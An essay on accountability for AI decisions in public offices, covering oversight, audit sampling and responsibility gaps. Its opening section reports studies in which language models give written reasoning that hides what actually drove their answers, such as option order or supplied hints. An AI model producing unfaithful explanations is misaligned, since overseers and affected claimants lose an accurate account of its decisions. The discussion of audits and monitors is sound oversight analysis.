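*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the causes of the output. Written reasoning often fails this test. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the order. When researchers included the correct answer in the question as a hint, models often invented a derivation of it. Models have also corrected mistakes internally without correcting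 them in the written reasoning.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. This is a problem for a benefits office because many of its claims are easy. A model probably doesn't need written reasoning to determine that £1,700 is more than £1,000, so its reasoning on a simple refusal may be a less faithful record than its reasoning on a hard one.

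*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. Suppose the model writes that it is refusing a claim because the claimant's income of £1,700 exceeds the limit. This reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, which it seems to do. It is complete if it contains everything in the file that affected the answer, so it would be incomplete if the claimant's postcode also played a part. It is necessary if changing it changes the answer. An auditor could test this by replacing £1,700 with £900 in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model still refuses the claim, its answer did not depend on the income it had written.

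An auditor can also change the facts in a claimant's file. *Position* (2026), a paper about making language models consistent with themselves, describes a test that alters the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the model still refuses the claimant when her income is changed to £900, income does not fully explain the refusal. If it accepts her, the explanation has passed one test, but the postcode might still matter for somebody whose income is close to the limit.

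The tools that Busuioc criticised, which explain a model from the outside, don't avoid this problem.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not verify the decision. The model may have refused the claim because it treated £1,700 as the claimant's regular income. An explanation that reports this is accurate, but the reason it gives does not justify the refusal in law. The explanation still helps the claimant by showing her what to challenge, but somebody has to compare the refusal with the rule and the payslip to verify it.

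### The reasons officials give

The reasons officials give for their decisions are not verified either, so it would be unfair to reject a machine because its reasons cannot be verified. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A caseworker who believes that she refused a claim because of the applicant's income may be equally wrong about her reason.

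Courts usually assess the reasons officials give without asking them to prove that those reasons produced the decision. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords said that reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand how the official resolved the main issues in dispute. A court can apply this standard to the official's justification by reading the decision letter. American courts are openly reluctant to look further. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the agriculture secretary about how he had reached his decision.

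There is an exception for reasons that are plainly false. In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered why Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted to ask about citizenship in the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Government documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and his staff had looked for a department to request it. The court found the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back to him.

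A letter from a machine could therefore meet the ordinary legal standard without accurately describing how the model reached its decision. If the letter states that the claimant's regular income of £1,700 is over the limit, a court can see the mistake and set the refusal aside, whatever happened inside the model. The comparison with officials is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban machines because their reasons are uncertain. It is less reassuring about scale, because a hidden prejudice in a model could affect all 200,000 files, while a caseworker's affects only the files she handles.

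Faithfulness matters most for decisions that have no exact specification. If the rule is an income limit, an unfaithful explanation does little harm, because anyone can apply the limit again. But suppose the office refuses to waive a repayment and writes to the applicant that he could have budgeted better. That may be a lawful reason, but nobody can check by calculation whether it is the right one. If his foreign surname actually influenced the model's output, he could not tell from the letter. An auditor could run the request again under another surname, and a different result would be evidence against the stated reason, much as the documents were in the census case. The office could also commit to its written reasons on the day of the decision, so that it could not replace them with better ones if he later sued.

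## Whether the answerable official can judge the machine's performance

The director of the benefits office must answer for a system that she did not build and whose decisions she does not make. If the committee asks her whether it works well, she can repeat what the contractor told her, but the committee would learn more if she could judge the system's performance herself. To do that, she needs a standard that separates good decisions from bad ones, and access to cases, including refusals that nobody appealed. She needs the competence to assess those cases, or staff who have it and do not depend on the contractor. She also needs time to examine enough cases and the power to act on what she finds.

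Policymakers usually ask for something narrower, which is human oversight of individual decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. The director has to judge the machine's performance across 200,000 decisions a year, though much of what she knows about them will come from such reviewers.

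### The conditions in a benefits office

For most claims the standard is easy, because the statute sets an income limit that anyone with the true facts can apply.

Access is harder, but the American food assistance programme, SNAP, offers a good model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how states draw a random sample of recipients each month. Auditors recheck their files, interview them again and collect new information about their circumstances. The interviews matter because a file may not show a job that the claimant never mentioned. The director would also need a separate sample of people her office refused, since they are not among the recipients.

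A reviewer in this office has to know benefit law, not machine learning, to judge a result. The caseworkers know benefit law, but the system learned how to treat back pay from their decisions, so a caseworker may see a mistake the system makes about back pay and think it is correct.

The director may be able to correct a problem without switching off the whole system. If her contract allows it, she could send every claim with back pay to caseworkers and let the system decide the rest. If only the contractor can make that change and it takes six months, a problem she discovers in January will continue to affect claimants until July.

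The remaining condition, time, is mostly a matter of arithmetic. A caseworker might need ten minutes to decide a claim afresh and another five to compare her result with the system's and record any disagreement. Reviewing every claim would then take

200,000 × 15 minutes = 50,000 hours

a year, or about 30 full-time staff. The office could decide all its claims by hand with twenty. Narrower checks are cheaper. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers spent under five minutes per case when they checked only income, and where a broader check would have taken about seven and a half. At five minutes, the office would need ten reviewers, who would probably see the back pay but not a mistake about rent.

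The director needs only a sample to estimate the error rate. Reviewing 3,000 claims takes 750 hours, less than half of one person's working year. But the sample covers only 1.5 per cent of claims, so she would learn roughly how many people the system had wronged without finding most of them.

### Reviewers who miss errors

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean cases allow for up to 200 wrong decisions a year, assuming that reviewers notice every error. Let c be the share of errors that they do notice. If the true error rate is p, a reviewer reports an error in any one case with probability cp. A clean sample therefore limits cp, not p:

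cp ≈ 3/n, so p ≈ 3/(cn)

If c is one half, the bound is 400 wrong decisions a year, as before. Chohlas-Wood uses the same 50 per cent for a check of one part of a case, but only as an assumption in a simulation.

The director could measure c by planting files with known mistakes in the reviewers' work. If she planted 40 and they caught 20, her best estimate would be 50 per cent, but with so few files the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent. At 34 per cent, the bound rises to about 590 wrong decisions a year. The planted mistakes must also resemble the system's real ones, and she cannot plant kinds of mistake she has not thought of.

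A second reviewer would help if the two missed different errors. If each independently missed half the errors, a quarter would get past both, and the bound would fall to about 267. The bound would stay close to 400 if both misread the same payslips.

Reviewers can also change decisions that were right. In a year with 2,000 wrong decisions out of 200,000, reviewers who check every decision might correct half of the wrong ones but also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 198,000 right ones. They would remove 1,000 errors and add 1,980, leaving the office with 2,980 wrong decisions and 30 extra salaries to pay. For review to reduce errors, reviewers would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. If the system made only 200 errors a year, and reviewers still corrected half of them, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

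### How people treat a machine's advice

Green doubts that people can judge a machine's performance, and he reads the vast majority of the research as suggesting that they cannot reliably oversee algorithms. In one of his examples, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

But people do not always defer to machines. Researchers in the Netherlands showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told them that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In a second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source it came from. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found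 no automation bias. It did not find the difference by ethnicity either, perhaps because a scandal over childcare benefits had just made officials more alert to discrimination. Because this design compares trust in algorithms with trust in experts, it cannot rule out that people trust both too much.

*'Just like I thought'* reports similar selectiveness among Dutch police officers who tried out a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. If caseworkers behave the same way, they will catch only the machine's errors that they would not have made themselves.

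Training may reduce deference without improving judgment much overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which would have ruined the benefits office's figures above.

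Judges provide the best evidence from real public decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation before deciding on bail. The tool used a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5 per cent when the judge had. So the advice seems to have changed roughly one decision in eighteen, and most of the agreement was not due to deference. Before treating a high rate of agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, a court would need to know how often an official's decisions match the recommendations when the official has not seen them.

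The tool's advice did not change the judge's accuracy. The tool alone would have done worse, largely because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found almost the opposite about the value of judges' discretion. In another American city, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if they had released the same number on the algorithm's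 advice.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they judged performance by different standards. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, so a harsh tool scored badly. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and asked whether judges chose the right people to release. Comparing judges with algorithms requires first deciding which mistakes matter.

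The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm paid attention to relevant facts that it lacked, such as substance abuse. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by events outside the case, and released fewer people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault sometimes produced wrong risk scores. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Green accepts this as a case where staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. They could consult other information about the family, which could conflict with a strange score.

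*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found no sign of over-reliance. It cites *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), which studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges there departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety, and its influence declined over time. Taken together, the research fits the view that people are bad at telling which recommendations to reject, unless they have relevant information that the machine lacks. It gives little support to the idea that people generally obey machines.

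This evidence may not apply to a caseworker with 30 seconds per file, because judges are unusually independent and time pressure may increase reliance on a machine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out a weakness in controlled studies of oversight, which mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success.

Incentives also affect how people treat advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. In a benefits office, paperwork may create pressure to follow the advice. A workshop participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) worried that caseworkers using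 Avola, a tool that recommends decisions on benefits, might be short of time and might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to inspect if they disagreed with the tool. The director could reduce this pressure by also requiring reasons in a random selection of cases in which caseworkers agreed with the tool.

### An agent that knows more than its principal

Principal-agent theory is about cases where one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and cannot fully observe what the agent does. A car owner, for example, can't easily tell whether a mechanic replaced a part that was still good. Principals usually respond by monitoring the agent, paying for results or choosing agents with a reputation to lose.

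*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to public bodies that delegate to AI. The theory assumes that agents are self-interested and may shirk. An AI system may have no interests, but biased data or a badly defined objective can still make its results differ from what the principal wanted. The theory also assumes that the principal can dictate terms, which is less true when a government depends on a vendor and has lost the staff who used to do the work.

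The idea of a competence-control dilemma comes from research on delegation in politics. Principals want capable agents, but the more an agent's expertise exceeds their own, the harder the agent is to monitor or overrule.

Suppose that the law requires an office either to grant or to refuse each claim, that the system decides 99 per cent of claims correctly and the director 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system is right and she is wrong in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9 per cent of all claims, while she is right and the system is wrong in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9 per cent. The system is therefore right in eleven disagreements out of twelve. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, the share of claims decided wrongly rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, but if she never overrules it, she corrects none of its errors.

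The official can decide whom to believe by looking at what the disagreement is about. Once she sees the words "back pay" on a payslip, the system's 99 per cent accuracy is no longer a reason to trust it, because it gets every such claim wrong. She only has to recognise a decisive fact when somebody shows it to her, and she can do that without being better than the machine at deciding claims. The best judges in the bail study seem to have done something like this.

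A more competent agent also gives its principal less reason to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one because they put in less effort. The effect may become harder to reverse over several years, which Wuttke and colleagues call dependency. An office that stops deciding claims gradually loses the people who could tell whether the machine decides them well.

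### A procurement office

A procurement office handles far fewer cases. If it awards 150 contracts a year, a senior official can spend a day on many of them, but she may not have a standard to judge them by.

In a tender for a school building, bid A might get 90 out of 100 for price and 60 for quality, and bid B 70 and 85. If price counts for 80 per cent, A wins by 84 to 73. If the two count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. A wins whenever price counts for more than about 56 per cent. If the machine picks A, an official who prefers B disagrees with whoever set the weights but has not found an error by the machine. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) calls it the oversight fallacy to attach accountability to visible results when somebody settled the important choices earlier, in the system's design.

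The quality marks are judgments. The official could ask a panel of experts to mark some bids again, but experts differ. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, three expert reviewers assessed 280 AI-assisted research runs using the same written criteria. The average agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two panels would choose different winners in a quarter of tenders, a machine that matches one panel in three quarters of tenders may be as good as the other panel, or it may be making real mistakes that look like differences of judgment.

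Waiting five years would show the official whether bidder A's roof leaks, but it would not settle the matter, because there would be no school built by bidder B to compare it with.

The official can still judge some things well. She can check whether the winning bid arrived on time and whether the marks add up. She can submit the same bid under another company's name to see whether the mark changes. She can also decide what the weights should be before the bids arrive, and defend them herself.

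### A machine that sets interest rates

The third office is a hypothetical central bank that lets an AI system set its interest rate eight times a year, with a target of 2 per cent inflation. The governor answers to parliament for the system's decisions.

Economists have long discussed whether a formula could do this. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate each year, which a computer could have arranged. In 1993 John Taylor proposed a rule that described American policy at the time quite well:

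i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 4 per cent and output 1 per cent above normal, the rule gives a rate of 7.5 per cent.

Anyone can check this calculation, but it is harder to check whether 7.5 per cent was the right rate. Nobody observes the normal level of output directly, and statisticians revise their estimates of it for years. If output was 1 per cent below normal, the rule would have given 6.5 per cent with the correct figure. In 2001 Athanasios Orphanides showed that the rule could give substantially different rates with revised figures than with those officials had at the time.

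The governor would also get evidence about the machine's performance late. A change in interest rates may take about two years to have its full effect on inflation, and by then the system will have made another sixteen decisions. If inflation is then 3 per cent, the cause may be the rate, a war or a bad harvest, and nobody can observe what inflation would have been at a different rate.

Waiting longer would help very little. Suppose that inflation stayed within one point of the target in 70 per cent of years under the old committee, and that the machine would manage 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, parliament would need about

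((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 152 years

of results, even if each year were independent of the last.

Human central bankers present the same difficulty, and parliaments still hold them to account. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, explaining why and what the Bank intends to do. Members of its rate-setting committee publish their votes and answer MPs' questions. Since nobody can establish the right interest rate, these procedures mostly test whether the reasoning made sense given what people knew at the time.

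A governor could demand something similar from the AI system. It could publish forecasts of inflation and unemployment with every decision, and outsiders could score them. It could also compare its interest rate with the one Taylor's rule gives and explain any large gap. In 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Federal Reserve to make such comparisons, but it never became law. Good forecasts would be evidence of competence, though a system could forecast inflation well and still accept too much unemployment to reduce inflation.

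| | Benefits office | Procurement office | Interest rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions a year | 200,000 | 150 | 8 |
| Standard for one decision | The statute, for most claims | Weights and marks that people dispute | A target, but no known right rate |
| When results appear | As soon as somebody checks the facts | Years later, for the winner only | About two years later, mixed with other causes |
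| Main obstacle | Time | Disagreement about merit | Too few results |
| What the official can judge | The error rate | The weights, and consistency | Forecasts and reasoning |

The official's ability to judge the machine therefore does not increase with the importance of the office. The benefits director is in the best position to find out how well her system performs, even though she has the least time per decision.

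### Help from auditors and other machines

Auditors can make up for an official's lack of time and competence, but they can't settle what counts as merit when people disagree about it, or find out what a different interest rate would have done. They therefore help most in the benefits office.

They need independence too. From October 2027, American states whose SNAP payment errors reach 6 per cent of benefits will have to pay for part of those benefits. This gives states a strong reason to reduce errors, but also a reason not to find them, because their own auditors do the checking. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal claims that they had biased their reviews to report fewer errors.

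Another AI system could do much of the searching. Chohlas-Wood simulates one that reads case files and flags specific discrepancies for a human reviewer. He assumes that it flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, that 80 per cent of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 per cent of the real errors. Under these assumptions, review based on risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review based on both scores and flags.

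Under the same assumptions, the second system would correctly flag 1,600 of the benefits office's 2,000 back-pay errors and raise 400 false flags. Reviewers would need about 167 hours to check the flags, roughly a month's work for one person, and would correct 1,280 errors. Reviewing every claim would take 50,000 hours. The saving is large enough that an office should try it, but the 80 per cent figures are assumptions, and nobody has shown that an AI system can achieve them on real SNAP files. If the second system reads payslips the same way as the first, it will flag none of the 2,000 errors.

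It would also determine which claims the reviewers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. The director should therefore add some randomly chosen unflagged claims to those the reviewers check.

Somebody then has to check the second system. A third could do that, but it would need checking too. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) raises a related difficulty about the supervision of banks. An authority that makes all its decisions with a single AI system may want to run several, but must then decide what to do when they conflict. A majority vote works only if the systems fail on different cases.

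*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that overseers check one another, rather than form a chain with someone unchecked at the top. In its example, an AI system assesses applicants from transcripts and may misjudge some because the transcription works badly for them. Some staff oversee individual decisions, others the whole system, and others its compliance with rules. Each group reports problems to the others, and those who oversee the system or its compliance can stop the AI's assessments. All three groups could still share a false assumption.

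In the benefits office, the regress can end sooner. People can establish the correct answers for some files independently, for example by interviewing the claimant and telephoning her employer, and checkers at every level have to match those answers. A caseworker can test the third system on such files without understanding any of the three. The director cannot be certain that her test files cover every kind of error, but she can add each new kind as she discovers it. There are no such files for interest rates, so adding more checkers produces more opinions without showing which is right.

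### Ministers and their experts

This may seem to demand too much, because ministers already answer for experts whose knowledge they lack. A health minister need not be able to read a clinical trial, and few transport ministers could check the calculations for a bridge. Perhaps democracy can cope with software as it does with engineers.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the director must understand how her system works. Ministers rarely assess the bridge calculation themselves. They rely on other engineers, who can check it and gain something by finding a mistake, and on a profession that can expel people for bad work. The minister needs to know whether these arrangements work, which is much easier to judge than the strength of a beam.

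The comparison holds where people outside the machine's influence can examine its work and disagree with it in public. The benefits office could meet this condition with independent auditors. The comparison weakens when the only checkers are other AI systems trained on similar data, or when the office no longer employs anyone who can decide a claim.

Performance is also harder to judge when one system decides every claim. A transport minister can compare a careless engineer's bridges with other engineers' bridges, but the office has no claims decided without the system to use for comparison. The director could provide some by having caseworkers decide a random 2 per cent of claims without seeing the system's answer. That is 4,000 claims a year, or about 670 hours of work at ten minutes each, and the office would also keep a few people who still know how to do the job.

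A finance minister already can't tell whether the central bank's last interest rate decision was right, and neither can most economists. She has to rely on the arguments among the bank's committee members and the forecasts that outside economists publish. If an AI system that set rates became much better than all of these people, their disagreement would become less and less useful for deciding whether to trust it, and she would have nothing better to rely on.

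## Whether a machine's error can leave nobody to blame

An official who had no way of judging a machine's performance has a fairly good excuse when the machine makes a mistake. The people who built it may have good excuses too. If everybody does, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to be responsible for the harm but it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make such gaps common.

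### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, we hold the person who lit it responsible. If it explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because the user could not have controlled that. Occasionally nobody has enough control. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

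Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and that the records that led the vehicle into the hole did not exist when it left Earth.

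The same argument applies to a public office that uses a learning system:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee a learning system's particular errors.
3. The system is not to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. He assumes that the machine is blameless and focuses on the people around it. That assumption needs little defence here, since a program has no career or liberty to lose, but his claims about people are more doubtful.

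### What people can control and foresee

Matthias's most convincing examples are machines that go on learning while people use them. A lift in an office tower may learn by trial and error where to wait for passengers, so its makers have to allow it some errors. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The contractor for the benefits system can instead finish training it and hand over a fixed version for the office to test. The director cannot choose what the system learned from old files, but she can choose whether it decides claims, which claims it decides and how soon somebody checks the results. Johannes Himmelreich made a similar point about autonomous weapons in 2019, when he rejected the assumption that commanders have no control over whether these weapons inflict harm.

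Whether anyone could foresee an error depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have known that the system would refuse this particular claimant, but anyone who knew it had been trained on caseworkers' mistakes about back pay could have expected it to repeat them. Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords found in his favour because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

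An office can also foresee errors without knowing of any specific weakness. If a system gets one claim in 10,000 wrong, it will make about 20 wrong decisions in a year of 200,000 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is about one in 485 million. A director who knows this cannot say she did not expect the system to wrong anybody. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that ordinary ideas about responsibility can cope with such cases, since people can be responsible for choosing to use a machine they know is unpredictable. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020) also denies that the technology creates a gap.

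Matthias anticipates this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but calls this a different point. He also thinks statistics do not help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee how any one lift will run.

The director cannot tell from an error rate which claims the system will get wrong, and so may be unable to prevent a particular refusal. But we often blame people for an earlier choice. We blame a drunk driver for driving drunk, even if he could not have stopped when a child stepped into the road. In the same way, a claimant can blame the director for adopting the system without testing it.

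### Risks worth taking

This reply does not completely close the gap. Suppose the office's caseworkers made 150 wrong decisions a year. After careful tests that covered back pay and foreign income, the director replaced them with a system that makes 20. She knew the system would wrong some people, but keeping the caseworkers would have wronged more. When the system refuses a claim it should have granted, it is hard to say what she ought to have done differently.

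Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody is to blame in such cases. They compare these cases to bridges that collapse even though the engineers took all reasonable precautions (described in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*). They think that society may accept this if it reduces the total risk and minimises the risk to each person affected.

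The duty to each person matters because a system can reduce total errors while making things much worse for a few people. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the 2,000 claims with back pay and get 1.5 per cent of the other 198,000 wrong, which comes to 3,170 errors a year. The system makes only 2,000 errors, more than a third fewer, but all of them are on the claims with back pay, so those claimants go from a nine in ten chance of a correct decision to none. If the director knew this and still adopted the system for every claim, these claimants could reasonably blame her, because she could have sent their files to caseworkers.

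Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume what is in dispute, since it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. This problem is serious for self-driving cars whose behaviour depends on data from many other drivers, but less so for the benefits office, where the statute determines the right answer to most claims. The director can test the system on the kinds of claim that caseworkers get wrong, and have somebody decide a sample of refusals again. If she does neither, she can't excuse herself by saying the technology was new.

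### Four kinds of gap

Even if nobody is to blame for an error, somebody may still have to answer for it. Matthias begins with two meanings of responsibility. A responsible person may be someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or someone whom others may rightly resent, thank or praise. His argument about control is mainly against resentment. The director can explain why she adopted the system even if she could not have predicted what it did.

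Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps and say that Matthias was really writing about the culpability gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the system still refused a valid claim |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | A caseworker cannot tell a colleague why she agreed with the system |
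| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The director cannot tell the committee why the system refused a claim |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to | The engineers think that wrong refusals are the office's problem, and the office thinks that they are the engineers' |

The public accountability gap concerns public offices by definition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it partly to a change in who makes the important choices. Caseworkers used to exercise discretion in direct contact with claimants, but automation passes much of that discretion to the programmers who translate the statute into software and the analysts who choose the data. Claimants never meet these people, many of whom work for companies that do not answer to parliament. Agencies also pass data to one another, so a claimant may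 not know whom to ask about a wrong entry. All this can happen even with simple software that does not use machine learning.

The active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong. Some people do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm. Others know they have this duty but lack the training to fulfil it or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. The moral accountability gap matters beyond relations among colleagues because it also weakens the director's account to the committee.

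A public office can probably tolerate the culpability gap more easily than the other gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated. But a legislature can make the office compensate victims whether or not anybody was at fault, and it can reward directors who find errors early. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) asks whether people's desire to blame someone for harm caused by AI should be satisfied or overcome.

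*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by John Danaher, goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is bad. This may comfort a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, but an office doesn't face such a choice when the law requires it to grant a claim. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. This seems about right for the benefits office, apart from a few unlucky errors.

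An office can owe an explanation even when it can't give a complete one. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) cites a principle of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that institutions are responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if they can't explain the results in detail. Johnson regards accountability as a social practice that people can build, partly by demanding explanations from those who think they owe none. If the committee keeps asking the contractor's engineers to give evidence, and parliament eventually requires them to, part of the public accountability gap will close without any change to the software.

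### Many hands and crumple zones

A responsibility gap exists only if even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame, so a committee that finds nobody to blame for a refusal may not be facing one. For an example of a gap, suppose an employer redesigns its payslips and prints each worker's payroll number where the wages used to be. The office's system reads the number as income and refuses a worker's claim. The office had tested hundreds of layouts and had sent the claimant the figures to check, but she was in hospital when the letter arrived. It would be unreasonable to say that anybody should have acted differently.

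In the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in 1980, people are at fault but are hard to identify. Suppose a designer shortened the claim form by removing the question about one-off payments. An analyst noticed the missing data and recorded every such payment as zero. A tester left out claims with back pay because they took too long to check, and a manager approved the system without reading the tester's note about this. All four were a little careless, but the committee sees only a wrong refusal and an organisation with several hundred staff. Better records would help it find them.

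In other cases the office blames the wrong person, whom Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose one caseworker has to approve all 800 of the day's decisions, at thirty seconds a file. When newspapers report the back-pay refusals, the office finds her name on the files and dismisses her, although she never had time to use her power to reject a decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes people in this position as averse to punishment but with no room for discretion.

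It matters which of these problems an office has, because the remedy for one can make another worse. An office that fears a responsibility gap may require a person to approve every decision, and so create a crumple zone. Better records would identify the four careless employees, but the redesigned payslip case has no culprit. If the committee insisted on finding one, it would probably blame whoever handled the file last.

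### Whether an official can take responsibility

In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could close a gap in responsibility by agreeing in advance to accept blame, and even punishment, for whatever autonomous weapons do. But blame implies fault, and an agreement cannot create a fault. Whether the director of the benefits office is to blame depends on whether she took every reasonable precaution, not on whether she agreed to accept blame.

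The philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead. His *AI and Responsibility* discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he dismissed it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's family an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she is not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

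David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Oimann and Tollon (2025) observe in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate about responsibility gaps parallels older debates about responsibility in general, and this disagreement is a good example. The director can leave the question to philosophers, since her office requires her to explain herself to the committee anyway.

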